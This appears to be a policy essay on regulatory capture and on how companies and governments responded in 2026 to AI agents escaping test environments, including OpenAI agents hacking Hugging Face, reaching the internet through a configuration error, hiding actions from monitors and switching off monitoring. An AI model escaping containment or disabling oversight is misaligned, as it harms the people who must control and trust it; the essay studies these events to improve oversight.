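A common remedy after such failures is to transfer a regulator's promotional duties to another body. The best-known example is the US Atomic Energy Commission. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. In the early 1970s, public hearings revealed that some of the commission's experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work and that their superiors had discouraged them from saying so. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion.

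Most of the regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their habits. Four years later, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. The NRC became much stricter after that, so the accident may have done more than the split to tighten regulation. But the old commission would probably have found it harder to tighten its rules while it was also trying to promote reactors. The separation isn't permanent. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

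The Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased offshore land to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected their rigs. It had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 offshore facilities. After the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill, the interior secretary broke up the agency. By October 2011, separate organisations handled leasing, safety and revenue.

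Many people blamed capture, especially because an earlier investigation had found employees accepting gifts from oil companies and using drugs with the companies' staff. Christopher Carrigan, who wrote about the MMS for Carpenter and Moss's book, was sceptical, because much of this misconduct took place in a Colorado office that sold oil, not among the officials who regulated drilling. In his view, the MMS neglected safety mainly because presidents and legislators of both parties wanted more oil and more revenue. If he is right, splitting the MMS would achieve little on its own, since all three new organisations still answered to the same secretary.

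The new safety bureau's record gives this some support. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

Congress also removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's central mission in 1996, after a crash in Florida and more than twenty years before the first MAX crash. The FAA's managers still depended on Boeing for expertise, and they knew that politicians wanted American manufacturers to succeed.

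Carrigan later compared many American agencies and found that those combining regulation with other tasks tended to perform worse, which suggests that separation helps somewhat. He also warned that separation makes coordination harder. An official who leases seabed knows things a safety inspector needs to know, and after a split the two may stop talking. The cases above suggest that separation works best when the new regulator also gets its own experts and source of information. Without them, its staff will keep relying on the people they were separated from.

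### Testing AI bodies for the same problems

UK AISI depends on access that companies can withdraw. Companies could use this dependence to co-opt the institute, but it doesn't show that they have. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that friendly voluntary testing may also make governments less willing to regulate effectively. They think institutes can limit the danger partly by being transparent.

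A researcher could look for co-optation by comparing the institute's tests before and after each agreement with a company, and by checking whether companies that received bad results still shared their next models. The public record is mildly reassuring, because UK AISI has published its finding that testers could break every system they tried. But that finding doesn't single out any company, so a critical report on one named model would be better evidence of independence.

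Since 2025 the American center's mandate has included supporting American industry as well as testing and standards. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, but the center regulates nobody, so it can't be lenient in enforcing rules. The danger is that its staff will choose tests that make American models look good. Their 2025 study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported a real weakness, but the result also served both parts of the mandate. The center's October 2026 guidance on AI agents deals with a problem that American companies also have, which is some evidence that it doesn't ignore American models' faults.

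The closest comparison for company safety teams is Boeing's delegates, but the delegates at least had a legal duty to a regulator. Rost argues that self-policing by AI companies goes beyond capture, because there is no outside regulator to capture. The companies write the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. This is an accurate description of their position, but not evidence of how they behave in it. An executive who could secretly overrule the safety team may never have done so.

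The number of recorded problems is also ambiguous. California's attorney general says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If staff came to treat these events as routine, the number is a sign of normalised deviance. It could also mean that staff were unusually careful to record minor failures. Their response to each event would show which explanation is right, for example whether they investigated the fortieth as thoroughly as the fourth.

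*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a RAND paper by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda by influencing which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven thought that officials might defer to companies because of the companies' prestige. The experts worried mostly that company influence would lead to weak rules or none.

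The interviews show which channels of influence to watch, but they don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, because the experts reported their impressions and influence is not always harmful. A company that persuades officials to study hacking before bias may have misled them, or it may have been right that hacking was more urgent. The agenda-setting result is still a useful warning for AI institutes, because an evaluator can report everything she finds and yet serve a company's interests if its engineers persuaded her to study the wrong risks.

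### Signs that outsiders could observe

An integrity test should look at occasions when doing the job cost something. The signs in the table do this, although each can mislead.

| Sign | Why it is informative | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone records each time a manager overrules safety advice, with a name and a reason | Managers have to defend the decision later | Staff may soften their advice so that nobody needs to overrule it |
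| Releases slip because of a test result | The company loses money by waiting | A company may blame safety for an ordinary delay |
| Evaluators publish findings that a company wanted to keep back | They risk losing access | They may fight over minor findings and give way on major ones |
| A company with a bad result still gets the hard tests next time | The evaluators have not bargained the tests away | The tests may have become easy for newer models |
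| Staff who object keep their jobs and get promoted | Others learn that they can object | People with serious objections may already have left |

We learn almost nothing about a safety team from one or two launches without a delay, but a longer record is more informative. Suppose a sound team would delay one release in ten, a hollow one would delay one in a hundred, and we start out thinking the two equally likely. After five releases without a delay, the chance that the team is sound is still 38%. After twenty, it is 13%. If outsiders learn of at least one delay among the twenty, the chance is 83%. These rates are invented, and a company whose developers fix problems early would need fewer delays.

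Outsiders currently see little of this evidence. OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for two delays, which outsiders know only because its chair testified about them in a lawsuit. Records of disagreement at the FAA proved valuable because, years later, congressional investigators could find the written objections of specialists who had opposed the rudder decision.

An AI company could keep a similar log and let an outside auditor hold a copy, so that managers couldn't edit it after an accident. Each entry would state what the evaluator advised, who decided otherwise and why. The company could publish the entries a year later with its technical secrets removed. A government could do the same for its own institute whenever a minister or official held back a finding.

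## What a serious incident changes in companies and governments

Managers and ministers seldom agree to outside auditors or a log of overruled advice while everything is going well, but a serious incident can quickly change their minds. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. By December, OpenAI had paused training twice, outside evaluators had started working inside two AI companies, and the British government had proposed new legal powers. Whether such changes last depends mainly on what people do while they are still alarmed.

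### How a crisis helps and why the help fades

The political scientist John Kingdon observed in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that most proposals exist long before the crisis that gets them adopted. Specialists refine them for years while waiting for a problem that will make legislators listen. A serious incident gets legislators' attention and makes the proposals harder to oppose. A company that had dismissed incident reporting as needless paperwork would have to repeat that to journalists asking about an attack that happened the same week. Legislators who want to act at once also tend to pick a proposal that somebody has already drafted.

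A crisis can also hurt a safety body if people blame it for the failure, as they blamed the Minerals Management Service after the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill.

Anthony Downs explained in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) why alarm rarely lasts. In his issue-attention cycle, experts worry about a problem for years while the public ignores it. Then an event alarms people, and they feel confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would require, which often includes giving up some of their own convenience or income. Some lose heart, others get bored, and the news media turn to a newer problem. The old one then gets only occasional attention, though usually more than it did at the start.

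The same cycle might occur inside an AI company. In the week after an incident, an evaluator asks for 1,000 chips and gets them the same day. Nine months later, a product manager asks for 500 of them back, and nobody in the meeting remembers why the evaluator needed so many.

More than half of the federal agencies that Lewis counted closed, which suggests that Downs was too optimistic in thinking that bodies and programmes created at the peak of attention almost always survive its decline. But a law can outlast the support that passed it. Suppose that 70 of 100 legislators support a reporting law just after an incident, and that the number falls by five a month until it settles at 40. A bill that is ready after three months passes with 55 votes, while one that takes six months fails with 40. Once the first bill is law, its opponents need 51 votes to repeal it. Even after support has settled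 at 40, many of the other 60 legislators don't care about the law either way, so it will probably stay.

Downs expected attention to fade fastest when a problem harms few people directly and comes from something that benefits many others. Both are true of AI agents that escape from tests. He also thought a problem had to stay dramatic to hold the public's interest, and AI has stayed dramatic so far. In September 2026, for example, news emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It is too soon to say whether AI will follow Downs's cycle, because less than five months passed between the announcement in July and early December.

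### The 1962 drug amendments

The American drug law of 1962 is a good example of a response that lasted. Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. He introduced a bill in 1961, and by the summer of 1962 other senators had weakened it badly.

On 15 July 1962, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had kept thalidomide off the American market. Doctors in Europe had prescribed this sedative to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severely shortened limbs. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected in time. Kelsey had repeatedly told the manufacturer that its application was incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Congress then strengthened Senator Kefauver's drug bill and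 passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the article.

The new law followed Kefauver's proposal more closely than it addressed the thalidomide disaster. Its best-known rule required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked. This would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. But the law left out the part of the proposal that mattered most to Kefauver, a plan to lower prices by limiting patents.

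The law lasted partly because it kept a drug off the market until the FDA approved it. Previously, a drug could go on sale if officials did nothing. The requirement also became routine. Companies built departments to run clinical trials, and the FDA had outside experts review more than 3,000 products that it had approved under the old law. The experts found no good evidence of effectiveness for about a third. Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that FDA staff had already begun weighing effectiveness in the 1950s. If so, Congress wrote into law a practice that staff already knew how to carry out.

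The requirement also survived serious criticism. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Congress later let the FDA accept one good trial with supporting evidence, but kept the requirement.

### OpenAI's pauses and new routines

OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack it paused some uses of its strongest models in its research systems. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August and kept its largest planned training runs on hold. The company restarted the largest one ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

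OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems better and monitor them more closely. Its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered most dangerous and had missed some training and testing in which models used tools. In the new system, described in Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), automatic classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word) it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI says the security work took a lot of engineering and delayed its research at great cost. This presumably meant moving engineers from other projects, and managers can move them back at any time.

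The changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, where it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every connection OpenAI had kept open after the July attack for purposes such as logging and authentication.

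OpenAI fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October, with its most advanced models cut off from the internet. The public did not learn that training had resumed until 23 October. The offline rule may last longer than either pause, because engineers now have to ask for an exception to connect a model to the internet. But OpenAI alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough to end the rule.

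A new routine can also work poorly. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on their pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches. The Associated Press reports that, according to California's lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

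Changes made during a crisis can also weaken a safety team. OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its Preparedness team happened in the same weeks as its first pause, though not necessarily because of the attack. By 18 August, OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the rules that a safety team relies on, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

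### Outside evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company but for another organisation, and can see some of what the company's own staff see. Evaluators had wanted this kind of access for years, because they usually got a model only when it was nearly ready for release. The testing group Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack.

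The attack made companies more willing to listen. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same that day.

Six METR staff have since moved into Anthropic, which announced their arrival on 15 October. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. They can't see customers' data or legal advice, and they normally can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed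 in advance, and METR may say publicly if it thinks the cuts go too far.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the people controlling them. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

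Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a manager ignored three alerts. If the evaluator can find the alerts in records she is allowed to see, she can publish the finding. Otherwise she has to ask OpenAI to confirm it, and if OpenAI declines, she can report only that it declined.

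Evaluators may also have trouble reaching employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's staff, and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI responds in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

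The companies have some reason to be careful, because an evaluator who knows several companies' secrets would be an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

Funding for evaluators is another difficulty. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August, which helps it avoid depending on the companies it examines. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly and also runs a joint business with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the company.

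Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that an AI company can send its evaluators away, which a bank can't do with its examiners. OpenAI may only have to wait for its pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research to end. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. If the pilots began when the groups announced them, Transluce's would end around Christmas and Apollo's in March 2027. Even evaluators who stay may have little influence, and Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this could happen if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions.

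### Britain's cyber bill

Before the attack, the British government already had a suitable bill in Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it had introduced in November 2025 to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed adding a power to shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. According to Mondaq (2026), ministers rejected the proposal and said that Britain could not "simply turn AI off".

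On 12 October, ministers put forward a milder idea of their own, saying they would consider using the bill to deal with AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). They also asked UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to work out how the government should respond to a major incident involving AI agents. A week later, they tabled an amendment, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The October budget then gave UK AISI its extra £120 million and provided £100 million for a new AI biosecurity laboratory.

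Critics disagree about how strong the amendment is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and punish those that refused. She objected that ministers had introduced it so late that Parliament had almost no time to examine it. Miller, in *Cyber security*, found it too weak. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and wrote that near misses would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with an example.

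Both critics could turn out to be right, because much depends on detailed rules that ministers will write after the consultation, when public attention may have moved on. Companies subject to the rules will still take part, since they employ staff to answer consultations. In November a House of Commons committee proposed a separate bill and a new regulator, which would settle more of the details in statute but take longer.

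### The United States before and after the midterms

The White House's first response was talks about safeguards, due on 4 August, with executives from four leading AI companies. ITPro's *Reports* predicted that the safeguards would remain voluntary. The White House Accord, which followed eight weeks later, is voluntary. The president's Super Intelligence Force can only recommend laws.

The midterm elections on 3 November made legislation more likely. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. They cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Some of those voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of support for safety rules.

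Lori Trahan is drafting a stricter FRONTIER Act that would reportedly expand incident reporting, and she may go ahead without her Republican co-author. House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts to find out why and advise Congress. Caucuses have no legal powers and must register again in every new Congress.

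The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Democrats will need at least four Republican senators to end debate on a bill, and then the president's signature. To override a veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Their planned investigations into chip exports and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia will also take up their time. Some incoming committee leaders have opposed a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

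States may act sooner. Democrats won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. These officials could use existing consumer laws to bring cases like California's against OpenAI.

### Who acted faster, and whose changes last

The table lists the main responses, with time counted from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July. It can be used to check whether companies act faster than governments and whether the changes governments make last longer.

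| Response | How soon | Who can reverse it | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause | Days, though announced after four weeks | OpenAI | Over |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring | Four weeks | OpenAI | Still company policy in November |
| OpenAI's offline training | Ten weeks | OpenAI | Apparently in force |
| White House Accord | Ten weeks | Any company that signed it | In force, but voluntary |
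| UK plans for agent incidents | Twelve weeks | Ministers | Under way |
| METR staff inside Anthropic | Twelve weeks | Anthropic | In place |
| UK amendment on AI incidents | Thirteen weeks | Parliament, though ministers can write weak rules | Part of a bill that MPs debated in late November |
| Extra money for UK AISI | Fourteen weeks | A later chancellor | Announced |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Seventeen weeks | OpenAI, or nobody if the pilots simply end | In place as pilots |
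| California's lawsuit | Seventeen weeks | The attorney general or a court | Undecided |
| Stronger FRONTIER Act | More than fifteen weeks | Congress and the president | Still being rewritten |

OpenAI acted fastest when it only had to give its own staff an order, and more slowly when it had to share control. The British Parliament was considering an amendment four weeks before OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators, and California sued on the day of the announcement.

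Governments can also act within days when the law already lets them. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash and kept it grounded for 20 months, far longer than either of OpenAI's pauses. No American federal agency had a comparable power over AI models in July 2026. Mandatory incident reporting would probably speed up a government's response even if officials gained no other power, because a government can only respond to incidents it knows about.

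A quick government order can be as temporary as a company's pause. The interior secretary suspended deepwater drilling about five weeks after the *Deepwater Horizon* explosion and lifted the suspension in October 2010. None of the government responses to the 2026 incidents has yet been through a change of government, so we can only predict how long they will last. If they become law, the amendment and the FRONTIER Act would be the hardest to undo. Unlike the 1962 drug law, neither would require official approval before a product could be sold.

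Industry can also create a safety body that lasts. American nuclear companies founded INPO within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident. It still inspects their plants more than 45 years later, and a company would find it very hard to quit. By contrast, if Anthropic asked METR's evaluators to leave, it would face criticism and perhaps some resignations, but no law would require it to let them back in.
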